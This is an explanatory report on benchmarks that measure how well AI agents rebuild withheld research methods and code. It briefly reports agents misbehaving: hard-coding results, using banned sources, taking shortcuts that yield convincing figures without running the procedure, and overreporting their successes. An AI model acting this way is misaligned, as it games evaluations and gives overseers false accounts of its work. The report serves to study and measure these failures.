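# Measuring how well language models reconstruct withheld methods from partial descriptions

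## What does it mean to reconstruct a withheld method?

Researchers and companies often publish only part of a method. A paper may describe a program without including its code, or report a result without listing every setting behind it. A withheld method is a procedure, or part of one, that exists but is missing from the public material. Reconstructing it means producing the missing part, or something that does the same job, from the available information. Engineers and scientists have long done this by hand, usually slowly, and researchers now run experiments to measure how well AI systems do it. In those experiments, "withheld" means only that the experimenters know the method and do not show it to the system.

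The systems are large language models, AI models that learn from large amounts of text to perform tasks such as writing, translating and summarising. During training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model (its weights) to reduce errors. An agent is a language model that can run commands, write and execute code, and act over many steps, with little or no human oversight according to the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems. Many of the experiments on withheld methods are benchmarks for agents, since rebuilding a method usually means writing a program and seeing whether it works.

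### Code, details and ideas

Sometimes only the code is missing, and the reader has to write it from a paper that describes the method in full, or is meant to. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) set agents this task with twenty machine-learning papers. The agents had to write all the code from scratch and were not allowed to use the original code. This mostly tests engineering, but it is demanding work, and Starace and colleagues estimate that a human expert needs at least several days per paper.

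The description itself can also leave out details, such as a threshold, a rule for discarding bad data, or a correction made before the final calculation. These omissions are often unintentional. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, had agents retrace thirteen astronomy papers from *Nature* and found that eleven left open at least one choice needed to get from the public data to the published number. An expert in the field might make such a choice without noticing it.

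Other omissions are deliberate. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (Gracia, 2026) evaluates a program that picks out fast-growing research topics. The French company Loxyn keeps the program's specification secret for commercial reasons. Gracia discloses that the program relies on exact counting statistics and has twenty constants, but not the values of those constants or even what information the program reads. Gracia also leaves out some results, explaining that they "would offer a target for rebuilding it".

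Sometimes the withheld part is the central idea of a piece of work, and the model has to come up with it. *Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) measures in bits how much guidance a model needs to do this.

The boundaries between these kinds of withholding are blurry. A description that omits enough details also omits the idea, while a one-paragraph abstract may reveal the idea but almost none of the details. The kind an experiment uses still matters. Turning a complete description into working code doesn't show whether an agent could have thought of the method, and a model with good research ideas may be unable to implement any of them.

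### The parts of a test

Every reconstruction experiment needs a hidden target that the experimenters have and the model does not see. The target can be something other than code, such as a figure. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), each agent received a paper with one figure removed and had to regenerate the figure by writing a program and running the experiments. The hidden target makes scoring possible, but it also limits what the experiments can show, because somebody must already know the method, and if the method is public, the model may recall it from its training data (memorisation) rather than reconstruct it.

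The information condition is the exact material the model receives in one arm of an experiment. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) varied only this condition, giving agents either a paper's abstract or its full text. The condition is easy to misdescribe, because agents often receive more or less than "the paper". Starace and colleagues gave their agents an addendum to each paper with clarifications from the original researchers, so the agents faced fewer gaps than an ordinary reader would. The agents could also browse the web, except for a list of blocked sites. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), a study of social-science results, coding agents worked from the original data and a methods description that another language model had extracted from the paper. They saw neither the original code nor the results. The extracted description was occasionally incomplete,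 and some reproductions failed for that reason rather than through the coding agent's error.

The next consideration is resources, meaning time, computing hardware, the number of attempts, and feedback. Feedback probably deserves the most attention. A model that must answer once, in text, can only guess, whereas an agent that can run its program, measure the result and try again can find by search what it doesn't know, at least where a good result is easy to recognise.

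Finally, an experiment needs a rule for success. Some experiments compare a single number, such as accuracy on data that the agent never saw. Others use a rubric, a list of separately graded requirements whose weighted scores give the total. A second language model (a judge model) often does the grading. Human raters can also judge the results. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, raters compared several attempts at the same figure and were told to consider the scientific approach and the outcome, and to ignore differences in colours or axis ranges.

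### Method match and functional match

Criteria for a successful reconstruction differ most in whether they require the same procedure or the same performance. A method match means the model recovered the procedure the original researchers used. A functional match means the model's version performs as well as the original on a chosen measure, whatever procedure it uses.

Cognitive science has an older version of this distinction. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) attributes to Zenon Pylyshyn the view that two systems are weakly equivalent if they produce the same outputs from the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm on the same underlying architecture. Software reverse engineers make a similar distinction. Mandel, Choksi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* that engineers who treat a product as a "black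 box", without opening it, want a copy that responds to each input as the original does and do not care about the mechanism. A functional match as defined here can be looser still. For example, two image classifiers may both be right 90% of the time but make their mistakes on different images.

An invented example shows how much the choice of rule can matter. Suppose a laboratory publishes most of the recipe for training a model but leaves out four settings, such as the size of each adjustment to the weights and the number of examples used for it. Each setting has five plausible values, so there are 625 combinations. Suppose also that 25 of them, including the laboratory's own, produce equally good models. A single blind guess then has a 1 in 625 chance (0.16%) of being a method match and a 1 in 25 chance (4%) of being a functional match.

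If the guesser can train and measure ten different combinations, the chance that at least one is among the 25 good ones rises to about one in three. With enough computing power to try all 625, the guesser is certain to find a functional match. But the chance of a method match is still only 1 in 25, because the 25 best combinations perform equally well and the guesser can't tell from their performance which one the laboratory used. More computing power can't improve those odds further, so the guesser would need other evidence about what the laboratory did.

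A language model can guess better than chance because settings follow conventions, hardware limits and the habits of earlier papers, and the model has read many papers. If it has a 60% chance of picking the right value for each setting, independently, it gets all four right about 13% of the time (0.6⁴), which is 81 times the rate expected by chance. But a laboratory may keep a setting secret because it is unusual. Suppose that for one of the four settings the model puts 90% of its probability on the conventional value, which is wrong, and spreads the remaining 10% evenly over the other four values. Its chance of a full method match then drops from 13% to about 0.5%. This is one reason to be careful about applying results from ordinary published papers to deliberate secrets, since the details people hide may be the ones that convention predicts worst.

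Wang and colleagues ran a real but much smaller version of this exercise on a 2022 paper about old stars near the centre of the Milky Way. The text left three choices open: which stars to include (three options), whether to exclude part of the sky (two), and whether to correct a known offset in the distance measurements (two). All twelve possible analyses ran without trouble and gave values for the spread of the stars from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs. Only one was near the published 2.70. The team fixed the twelve in advance and did not use the published figure to choose among them, which matters because an agent that knows the answer can keep adjusting its analysis until the result matches.

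Wang and colleagues argue that the agents had not recovered the method just by reaching the published number, 2.70. The agents had read the size of the distance correction in the paper, but they did not recognise that it should govern the later calculation until the twelve runs showed how much difference it made. A random pick would have given the published number one time in twelve, and a scoring rule based only on the number would have counted that as a success.

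Some benchmarks mix the two standards. In the rubrics of Starace and colleagues, some requirements concern whether the agent's code correctly implements a step that the paper describes, others whether that code ran, and others whether the results match. The total score therefore combines how well the agent rebuilt the method with how well it matched the results, and readers need the separate scores to tell how much each contributed.

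### Why people want the measurement

One reason to reconstruct a withheld method is to check published science. Independent reproduction is slow and brings little credit, so most papers are never reproduced. If agents could rebuild an analysis from its written description, journals could test far more papers. A functional match would not be enough, because an agent that gets the published number by a different method has not confirmed that the stated procedure produces it. Failures are also hard to interpret, since the agent may have made a mistake or the paper may have left out something essential. Wang and colleagues built their workflow largely to distinguish these two causes.

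Reconstruction can also help AI developers assess whether their models can do AI research. Several developers have safety frameworks that commit them to extra precautions once their models reach set levels of ability, and AI research is among the abilities they monitor. Starace and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, proposed their benchmark as a measure of this ability for the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Rebuilding existing research is only part of doing research, but it has a known answer, which new research lacks.

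The remaining reason is that people want to know whether withholding details protects anything. Companies act as though it does. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish because they were concerned that findings could reveal trade secrets. Gracia ran blind reverse-engineering tests on the paper about Loxyn's program, with scoring rules fixed beforehand, to see whether the published results revealed the program.

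The law makes the difficulty of reconstruction matter too. In the United States, as Mandel and colleagues explain, trade secret law protects information only if competitors cannot readily ascertain it by proper means, and reverse engineering is a proper means. A secret that takes months of skilled work to extract has kept its owner ahead for those months. If an agent can extract it in an afternoon, it may no longer count as a secret at all, and Mandel and colleagues think that this logic could reach most software that customers can download. Software that runs only on a company's own servers is in a different position, since outsiders can study its behaviour but never get its code. They can hope for a functional match there and have no way to confirm a method match. (Someone with only a partial written description is worse off again, with no product to probe.)

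When a withheld method is dangerous, reconstructing it risks more than lost revenue. Some developers of AI tools for biology restrict who may use them, or remove hazardous data before training, because the tools could help someone cause harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry group of leading AI developers, warns that agents may increasingly be able to approximate parts of a restricted tool from public literature, data and software. It calls for evaluations of whether agents can replicate closed tools from published papers. Functional match is the standard that matters here, since someone intent on misuse doesn't need the original design.

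In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, published by the research organisation GovAI in April 2026, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black conclude that safeguards which assume "coding is hard" may not last. They want developers of powerful biological tools to verify their users' identities, and developers of language models to test whether their agents can modify or build such tools, not just operate them. They also favour controls at physical chokepoints, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, which better coding does little to defeat.

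How worrying reconstruction would be depends partly on whether the agent could get the necessary data, which these experiments usually provide. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2, the protein-structure model, probably cost about $1 million to train at 2021 prices, while the public database it learned from took decades and roughly $12 billion to build. If a tool requires data like that and the agent can't get it, the agent could recover the whole method and still be unable to produce the tool. When the data is already public, protection depends entirely on withholding the method.

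## Can agents reproduce a paper's results when the authors' code is withheld?

When only the code is missing, current agents can usually rebuild part of a published experiment, but they seldom reach the published result. In two tests from autumn 2026, the best agents fully reproduced about one paper in seven. The two figures are close by coincidence, since the tests cover different sciences and define success differently. Skilled people also fail at this fairly often.

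### The human record

*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019), one of the few long records of human performance, covers one researcher's attempts to implement 255 machine-learning papers without looking at the authors' code. The papers dated from 1984 to 2017, and Raff succeeded with 162 (63.5%). He excluded any paper whose code he had seen before succeeding.

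Raff counted a paper as reproduced if newly written code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. Raff accepted approximate matches, such as a 300-fold speed-up where the authors claimed 700-fold. If the authors ranked their method against rivals, about 90% of the rankings had to hold.

Raff also recorded 26 features of each paper to see which were associated with successful reproduction. The strongest association was with how many times he had to read the paper before his program was nearly complete, and he reproduced every paper that needed only one reading. He also succeeded more often when papers stated their settings and less often when they had many equations per page. He never reproduced a paper that needed a computing cluster, despite having access to one.

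The most telling evidence about withheld details comes from Raff's emails to authors about 50 papers. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied (85%) and one of the 24 whose authors did not (4%). The most obvious explanation is that the replies supplied details that the papers lacked and that Raff could not work out alone. A reply may also have encouraged him to persist, and authors who answer email may write clearer papers. But encouragement alone seems unlikely to account for such a large difference.

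Raff did not record why his attempts failed at the time. He later recalled ambiguous notation, missing steps, formulas whose derivatives the reader had to work out, and small unstated settings that made a big difference.

Raff's 63.5% is not a score that a competent agent should be expected to reach in an afternoon. He picked papers that interested him, many of them for a software library he was writing, and some methods were so well known that lecture notes could fill the gaps. His longest effort took four and a half years, on and off.

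### Partial credit for a rebuilt paper

PaperBench, which Starace and colleagues released in 2025, set the pattern for testing agents on this task. Its 20 papers were among the few chosen for talks or spotlights at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. The team screened out papers that gave too little detail, needed several machines or depended on closed models. It then approached 42 authors, and 20 agreed to help.

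One original author of each paper helped to write its rubric, which took weeks. The rubric is a tree. At the top is the requirement that the agent has reproduced the paper's core contributions. Below it come the main parts of that job, and each part splits into smaller ones until an expert could check a single requirement in under fifteen minutes. These smallest requirements, the leaves, number 8,316 across the 20 papers. Each leaf scores 1 or 0, and every requirement higher up gets the weighted average of the scores directly below it:

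$$S_{\text{parent}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i S_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the importance that the rubric's writers gave to part $i$. The score at the top of the tree is the paper's replication score.

Suppose a hypothetical paper's rubric has two branches, one for building the method (weight 3) and one for matching the results (weight 1). An agent that passes three of the four equally weighted leaves in the first branch and none in the second scores (3 × 0.75 + 1 × 0) / 4, or 56%, without reproducing any results. This could easily happen with the real rubrics, where only 566 of the 8,316 leaves concern a match with the published results. The rest concern whether the code looks correct or whether it ran. However, the score depends on the weights of the leaves, not how many there are of each kind.

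Starace and colleagues banned agents from using the original authors' code or other people's replications. To enforce the ban, they searched the agents' logs for blocked web addresses and gave 10 of 646 runs a score of zero. They also reran each agent's program on a clean machine after the attempt, which made it easier to tell real results from numbers the agent had written into the code.

The addendum of clarifications gave every agent the kind of help that Raff got from only about half the authors he emailed. The scores therefore probably overstate how well the same agents would do with a paper whose gaps nobody had filled, especially if the gaps were deliberate.

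Grading one attempt by hand took tens of hours, so the team had a judge model, OpenAI's o3-mini, grade the leaves. It reached an F1 score of 0.83 against human graders, where 1 is perfect and both wrong passes and wrong fails lower the score. The judge scored 0.94 on whether results matched but only 0.72 on whether code was correct, which is where the agents earned most of their points.

The best agent in the main experiment used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and averaged 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 averaged 13.2%, and four other models scored below 10%. Eight people who had, or were studying for, a PhD in machine learning also took part. On three papers, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, while a version of the o1 agent that could not stop early scored 26.6%. The agent led at first because it wrote a lot of code within an hour, but its score hardly changed after that,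 and the people overtook it after about a day.

Most of the points in the 21% and 41% totals came from code that a judge model marked as correct. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 35.4% on the requirements about code, 1.8% on those about running it and 0.7% on those about results. The best human attempts scored 72.4%, 20.4% and 8.9%, so even capable people with 48 hours rarely matched the published results.

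These models are now several generations old. OpenAI still uses the benchmark, and includes a ten-paper version among the tests of AI self-improvement in its system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for GPT-5.2-Codex. A score on ten papers is hard to compare with the 2025 averages over twenty because the papers differ so much in difficulty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, averaged 5% on one paper and 41% on another.

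### One stated result per paper

A stricter approach is to check only whether the agent reaches one particular number. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) did this in *RECLAIM* with 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, another leading machine-learning conference. Before any agent started, they fixed the result to reproduce from each paper, the allowed margin of error and a limit on computing time. They chose the experiment that needs the least computation while still supporting the paper's central claim. For one paper on adapting models that link images and text, the target is an accuracy of 79.42% on EuroSAT, a standard set of satellite images.

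The agent receives the paper and whatever its authors released. It can see the published number, so the grading has to rule out copying. An auditor model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, treats the agent's final report as unverified and traces each number through the logs and saved files to the run that produced it. The auditor can recompute a score from saved outputs but does not repeat the experiment. A copied or hard-coded number reduces the grade to zero. Grades run from 0 to 10, and 8 or more counts as a reproduction. Human graders also scored the runs without seeing the auditor's grades, and the auditor's verdicts on which papers were reproduced agreed with theirs at an F1 of 0.82.

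Salunkhe and colleagues sorted the papers into three tiers according to what the authors had released. ("Weights" here means the trained model itself.)

| Tier | What the authors released | Papers | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Best of four agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Code, data and weights | 34 | 41% | 41% |
| Retrain | Code and data, no weights | 33 | 27% | 27% |
| Reimplement | No code, but the data is public | 33 | 12% | 15% |

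Four agents, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, Qwen3.6-27B and MiniMax-M2.7, succeeded in 13 of 132 attempts on papers without code. Partial success was much more common. At the Retrain tier, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Muse Spark 1.2 each earned a grade of 6 or better on about two-thirds of the papers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the strongest agent overall. Muse Spark 1.2 beat it at the Reimplement tier by five papers to four, but each agent tried each paper only once, so a difference that small means little.

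Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini to save money, so the percentages do not show the limit of what agents could do in 2026.

### Does missing code explain the drop?

DeepSeek-V4-Flash's fall from 41% to 12% is statistically significant (z = 2.7, where about 2 is the usual threshold), but the smaller change from Run to Retrain is not (z = 1.2). The fall may be due at least partly to differences between the papers in each tier, since Salunkhe and colleagues did not test an agent on the same paper with and without its code. Authors who release no code may work on harder problems or describe their methods less carefully, and either would lower the success rate by itself.

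The tiers also differ in the work they require. At the Run tier an agent may only have to evaluate a finished model, whereas at the Reimplement tier it has to write the method and may then have to train a model with it. Memorisation could widen the gap, since all four models came out after the papers and their training data may include the released code.

Raff tried to reproduce 255 papers without using their authors' code, and found no significant relationship between whether the code had been released and whether he succeeded. This is some evidence that papers without released code don't generally describe their methods worse, since he should otherwise have had more trouble with them. But these papers are older and habits have changed, and a study of this size could miss a modest difference.

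Code clearly helps when it exists. Of the 73 successful attempts in RECLAIM, 13 were on papers without code, and 58 of the other 60 ran the authors' own main program. Even so, the best agent failed on most papers for which it had everything. Salunkhe and colleagues contrast this with CORE-Bench, an older test in which agents rerun code that is already known to work, and which recent models have almost solved. Research code that nobody has checked in advance is much harder for agents.

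A controlled experiment would give agents the same paper and vary only their access to the code. Tests that delete functions from a working project come closer to this.

### Stronger agents and other sciences

*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested more capable agents on 93 papers, mostly from outside machine learning, in fields such as antenna design, photonics, computational chemistry and biology. (Its team, at UniPat AI, is not the one that built PaperBench.) Each task centres on one published claim. The agent gets the specialist simulation software, already installed, and a specification of the conditions to simulate, the quantities to measure and the evidence to submit. It can see the paper's published values but not the rubric.

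After the agent finishes, the evaluators rerun its program from scratch without network access and grade only the results of that rerun. They count a task as fully reproduced if its weighted rubric score is above 90%.

OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra did best, fully reproducing 13 of the 93 tasks (13.98%) with an average rubric score of 59.08%. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fully reproduced 12. For 71 of the tasks, none of the ten agents achieved a full reproduction. Results varied widely by field, with the agents averaging 84% on computational materials science and 34% on radio-frequency filters and related surfaces.

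A domain expert had built and run a private reference solution for every task, so Wu and colleagues knew that the required experiments could run with the software and time available. The failures are therefore unlikely to be due to impossible tasks. Impossible tasks could still explain failures in RECLAIM, where no person had repeated the experiments. Wu and colleagues' grading is easier to question. GPT-5.6-sol graded the requirements that needed scientific judgement for every agent, and it was also one of the ten agents tested, finishing fourth. Wu and colleagues also chose the 90% threshold, and a lower one would have produced more full reproductions.

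PaperBenchX also gives a rough idea of how well the most expensive models, which RECLAIM left out, would have done. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a later version of RECLAIM's strongest agent, fully reproduced 7 tasks, while GPT-6-Astra fully reproduced 13. If the same ratio held on RECLAIM, the best agents would reproduce perhaps a quarter of the papers without code. This is a guess based on a different set of tasks, and it could easily be too high or too low.

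### Reproducing a figure the agent cannot see

An agent that can see the published number knows what result to aim for. Replica, the company Inherent's test from *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, withholds part of that information by hiding the figure the agent has to reproduce. It has 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers. The agent can still read the rest of the paper's text, so it knows roughly what the figure is meant to support. The agents also had internet access, and figures from famous papers are not hard to find online, which is presumably one reason the grading includes a check for cheating.

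The agent gets 60 minutes and one-seventh of an H200, a high-end Nvidia AI chip. That is often too little to run the original experiment, in which case the instructions call for the most faithful small version. The judge model, GPT-5.5, can see the original figure. It scores how closely the new figure resembles the original, how well the new figure supports the paper's claim, whether the experiment tests what the authors described, how well the agent used its computing time, and whether the agent behaved honestly. The final score is the average of these five scores, so it combines functional match with method match.

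Inherent trained an agent called Faraday on 242 of the tasks, using the judge's scores as the reward. Faraday is a fairly small model, with 27 billion parameters, that plans the work and hands the programming to GPT-5.5, which is far larger. After training, Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks, which it had trained on, and on 60% of the 68 held-out tasks, which come from papers that apply AI to other sciences. The held-out tasks are the fairer test, and Faraday's average advantage on them was modest, at 6% over Claude Opus 4.8 and 8% over GPT-5.5.

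Faraday was trained with the same rubric-based judging, so some of its advantage may come from having learned what this judge scores highly. Human experts who ranked the same attempts agreed only weakly with the judge (a rank correlation of 0.19, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship). They also agreed little with one another (0.30), and the team had deliberately picked tasks on which two versions of the judge disagreed. In a separate study, people preferred Faraday's attempt to both rivals in 29 of 41 cases, but these were cases in which the judge had given Faraday a large lead.

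The individual attempts are more informative than the averages. One figure in the *Voyager* paper tests whether an agent can solve new tasks using skills it learned while exploring. Claude's best attempt started from a ready-made library of skills, some of which already solved the test tasks, so it didn't test whether learned skills transfer. Faraday, by contrast, ran the learning phase. In another task, GPT-5.5 working alone steered a neural network towards the expected behaviour, then selected a saved version that showed it. Shortcuts like these can produce a convincing figure without running the procedure it is supposed to be evidence for.

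All the agents did worse on newer papers. The researchers at Inherent suspect that this is because the experiments in newer papers need more computing power, which makes them harder to scale down, and because the models' training data contains less about those papers. If the second explanation is right, some of the success on older papers comes from what the models learned about them in training.

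### Why attempts fall short

Lack of computing power explains few of RECLAIM's failures. Salunkhe and colleagues gave the agents 10,208 hours of computing time on H100s, another high-end Nvidia chip, and the agents used 1,888 of them. Failed attempts used 29% of their budget on average. On the papers with the largest budgets, the agents used 6.2% of the time available and succeeded in one of 48 attempts.

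Starace and colleagues had seen much the same in 2025, when most agents stopped early and reported that they had finished or were stuck. They then removed the option of stopping and changed the instructions to encourage work in small steps. The average score for o1 rose from 13.2% to 24.4%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 21.0% to 16.1%, so making an agent keep working does not guarantee a better result. In PaperBenchX, too, agents that took more steps did not score higher (the correlation between steps and average score was −0.14).

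A bigger problem seems to be that agents don't check their work. The most common error, in 63 of RECLAIM's 400 attempts, was writing the method without comparing any part of it with the numbers in the paper. Of these 63 attempts, 38 were on papers without code. In another 46 attempts the agent ran the wrong experiment, and in 38 it measured the wrong thing among the authors' released files.

Another 76 attempts are harder to classify as errors, because the agent followed the method faithfully but its results fell outside the margin. Salunkhe and colleagues can't say whether the cause was the agent, random variation, different hardware or the paper itself.

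Successful agents that had to rebuild part of a method tended to test that part against a figure in the paper before spending computing time on it. Published papers contain many such figures. Someone trying to reconstruct a secret method from a partial description would usually have fewer, so success rates on published papers may overestimate how often such attempts would succeed.

The same weakness appears in PaperBenchX. On average, the agents scored 63% for setting up the scientific model, 62% for running it and 43% for validating the result. Wu and colleagues found that only 53 of the 304 attempts scoring at least 80% on both setup and running were full reproductions. In one photonics task, GPT-6-Astra got full marks for running the simulation but 41.9% for validation. The program worked, but much of the evidence for the published claim was missing or wrong.

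Agents' own reports of success are also unreliable. In RECLAIM, MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 reproductions, but the auditor confirmed only 10 of its attempts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash underreported its successes, with 19 reported and 27 confirmed.

### Why the scores do not fit on one scale

The tests differ in almost everything that affects a score, so these numbers don't show that agents went from 21% in 2025 to 59% in 2026, or that they manage 15% where a person manages 63.5%.

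| Test | What the agent gets besides the paper | Limit on one attempt | What the main score counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench (Starace and colleagues) | Clarifications from the authors | 12 hours, one mid-range GPU | Weighted share of requirements met |
| RECLAIM (Salunkhe and colleagues) | Whatever the authors released, and a stated target | A GPU budget set for each paper, up to 96 H100-hours | Share of papers whose target result the auditor confirmed |
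| PaperBenchX (Wu and colleagues) | A task specification and working simulation software | 4 to 72 hours | Share of tasks scoring above 90%; also the average score |
| Replica (*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*) | Internet access and research software, but one figure removed from the paper | 60 minutes, one-seventh of an H200 | Average of five graded qualities |

A score can change fourfold depending on whether it gives partial credit or counts only full reproductions. For the same attempts at the same 93 tasks, GPT-6-Astra scored 59% with partial credit and 14% without it. An agent that met 80% of the requirements on every paper would average 80% with partial credit without fully reproducing any paper.

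An agent's score also depends on how the benchmark weights its criteria. *PRBench* (2026), a test on physics papers, gives 60% of the score to the accuracy of the reproduced data and 5% to understanding the method. An agent that writes sound code but gets the wrong numbers would do badly there, though it could earn most of the points on PaperBench. For its central comparison, *Read the Paper, Write the Code* uses a program to check the reproduced tables against the originals cell by cell, without either kind of weighting.

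The four tests also select their papers differently. Starace and colleagues removed papers with too little detail, Wu and colleagues kept only tasks that an expert had managed to run, and Inherent chose famous papers so that human raters would know them. RECLAIM's papers are closer to what a reader finds at a conference, but it leaves out those that need more than 96 H100-hours or a paid service. No agent took all four tests, so a higher score on one could reflect a better agent or an easier test.

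Raff's 63.5% is even harder to compare with the agents' scores, because he could write to the authors, chose papers that interested him, and could return to a difficult one years later. Of the four agent tests, only PaperBench includes people working under nearly the same conditions as the agents, and that comparison uses only three papers and a model from 2024.

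## Can agents restore a part removed from a working project?

An agent that rebuilds a paper from scratch has to write a lot of code that has little to do with the paper's idea, such as data loading, and any of it can go wrong. In masking, experimenters delete a chosen part of a working project and ask the agent for a replacement that fits the rest, which spares the agent most of that work. In 2025 the best models succeeded on about four in ten deleted parts. By October 2026 the best agent could write replacements that outperformed the deleted code on 28 of 48 harder tasks, although a replacement can outperform the original without reconstructing its method.

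### What the remaining code gives away

For *LMR-BENCH* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025), twelve researchers chose 23 papers on language models and got each paper's released code running. They located the lines that carry out an algorithm described in the paper. If those lines did not already form a function (a named block of code that the rest of the program can call), the researchers rewrote them as one. They added a comment explaining the function's purpose, inputs, outputs and links to other files, deleted the function's code, and kept the original as the answer key. They recorded what the original returned for about three sets of inputs. A replacement passes if its outputs match the recorded ones, sometimes within a tolerance.

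The code around a removed part gives the agent many clues about what is missing. Suppose the agent finds an empty function called "select_top_pairs", with inputs called "scores" and "budget". The name describes the function's job, the inputs show that another part of the program has already computed the scores, and the line that calls the function shows what form the answer must take. The agent may only have to work out one rule, such as how to break ties. A company that keeps a method secret doesn't normally publish the rest of the program with an empty, named function where the method was, so an agent trying to reconstruct that method would usually lack these clues.

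In *From Reproduction to Replication*, Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025) gave an agent running OpenAI's GPT-4o a project that was missing one function, either with or without the project's paper. The agent succeeded on 35.3% of the functions with the paper and 34.1% without it, a difference of one function out of 85. It could often infer the missing function from others in the same project.

In *SciReplicate-Bench* (2025), Xiang, Yan and colleagues also found that the code helped more than the paper. Every model received the passage describing the missing algorithm. With only that passage, eight model configurations solved an average of 5% of the tasks, and letting them search the rest of the paper and its references made no difference. When they could instead search the project's code, look things up on the web and test their programs, the average rose to 21%. Adding the paper search to those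 tools raised it to 23.5%. Part of the gain came from producing programs that ran, since the share with syntax errors fell from 80% to 29%.

The paper mattered much more in *ResearchCodeBench* (Hua, Hua and colleagues, 2025), which gave models a recent machine-learning paper and asked them to fill a gap in its code. Having the paper raised the scores of the strongest models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, by up to 30 percentage points, but smaller models gained almost nothing or did worse. The paper may therefore have made little difference to GPT-4o's results partly because of that model's own limits. The choice of gaps probably matters too, because Hua and colleagues wanted to test ideas new to the models, and a new idea is harder to guess from the surrounding code.

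### The 2025 scores and the errors behind them

These four tests produced similar best scores, despite different tasks and pass rules.

| Test | Missing pieces | What counts as success | Best score in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMR-BENCH (Yan and colleagues) | 28 tasks from 23 papers | Passing about three test cases | 42.9% |
| SciReplicate-Bench (Xiang and colleagues) | 100 tasks from 36 papers | Passing all ten test cases | 39% |
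| ResearchCodeBench (Hua and colleagues) | 212 tasks from 20 papers | Passing the tests for each piece, with longer pieces counting for more | Under 40% |
| AutoExperiment (Kim and colleagues) | 85 functions from 4 papers, removed one at a time | Experimental results within 5% of the original's | 36.5% |

These scores come from models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, that are now far behind the best, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. The errors are more useful because some come from the papers and would cause problems for any reader.

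Yan and colleagues found that the largest group of their agents' errors (43%) came from an incomplete understanding of the problem. The agent typically grasped the general idea but left out something the paper only implied, such as a stopping rule or the starting values. Fragile code accounted for another 28% of errors, and failure to find something defined in another file accounted for 14%.

Xiang and colleagues tried to measure how well models understand an algorithm separately from how well they program it. They had each model label the steps in its code. GPT-4o matched those steps to the steps in the original code, and a search algorithm checked whether the links between them also matched. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 79% on this comparison, but only 39% of its programs passed the tests, so it could often outline the right procedure and still get the program wrong.

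Flaws in the papers caused some of the failures. Xiang and colleagues compared every description with the code and found four kinds of omission: settings such as the number of examples processed together, safeguards against problems such as division by zero, common design choices such as how to split the data, and programming practices such as when to stop training early. They then gave three models the missing information, along with corrections where the paper and the code disagreed. DeepSeek-V3's score rose from 22% to 47%, while GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini gained four or five percentage points. Missing details seem to have been DeepSeek-V3's main obstacle, while the other two models had further problems that better descriptions didn't solve.

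The results also depended on whether functional match or method match was measured. On LMR-BENCH, GPT-4.1's code passed the tests for 12 of the 28 tasks. Human graders judged nine of its 28 programs completely correct, and a judge model only two. Yan and colleagues attribute the judge model's lower count to its favoring code that resembles the original, even where another approach works. Three test cases can easily miss a mistake, so some of the 12 passing programs may fail on other inputs.

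### Removing several functions at once

AutoExperiment, a benchmark by Kim and colleagues, removes up to five functions at once. The functions average 26 lines, and each is needed for an experiment to run. The agent has to write the missing code, run the experiments and report the results. It can see the paper, but with all the numerical results removed.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 36.5% of the tasks with one function missing and 9.6% of those with two. Most models scored close to zero when five were missing. Kim and colleagues present the drop as evidence that replication becomes much harder as less of the original code remains.

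Much of the drop follows from multiplying probabilities. If an agent has a 36.5% chance of restoring each function, and the chances are independent, it restores two about 13% of the time (0.365²) and five less than 1% of the time. All four models did somewhat worse than this calculation predicts for two functions. GPT-4o, for example, restored both in 8.5% of tasks, compared with a predicted 12.5%. The shortfalls are small for a sample of 94 tasks, but they make sense if each deleted function also removes clues to the others. GPT-4o's results without the paper also fit this explanation. It did almost as well as with the paper when one function was missing, but it failed every task when four were missing.

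The same arithmetic applies to stronger agents on bigger jobs. An agent that restored 90% of functions correctly would get every function in a 20-function project right only about 12% of the time, unless it could find and fix its own mistakes.

Running the code helps with some of those mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared agents that could choose their own steps with a fixed sequence of searching, writing and running once. GPT-4o scored 35.3% when it could choose its steps and 8.3% with the fixed sequence. The agents' first attempts crashed 69% of the time, and a crash at least shows that something is wrong. But only 19% of runs ended with a correct program, compared with 29% that recovered to a working one, so an agent can repair a program until it runs and still have the wrong method.

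### Beating the deleted code

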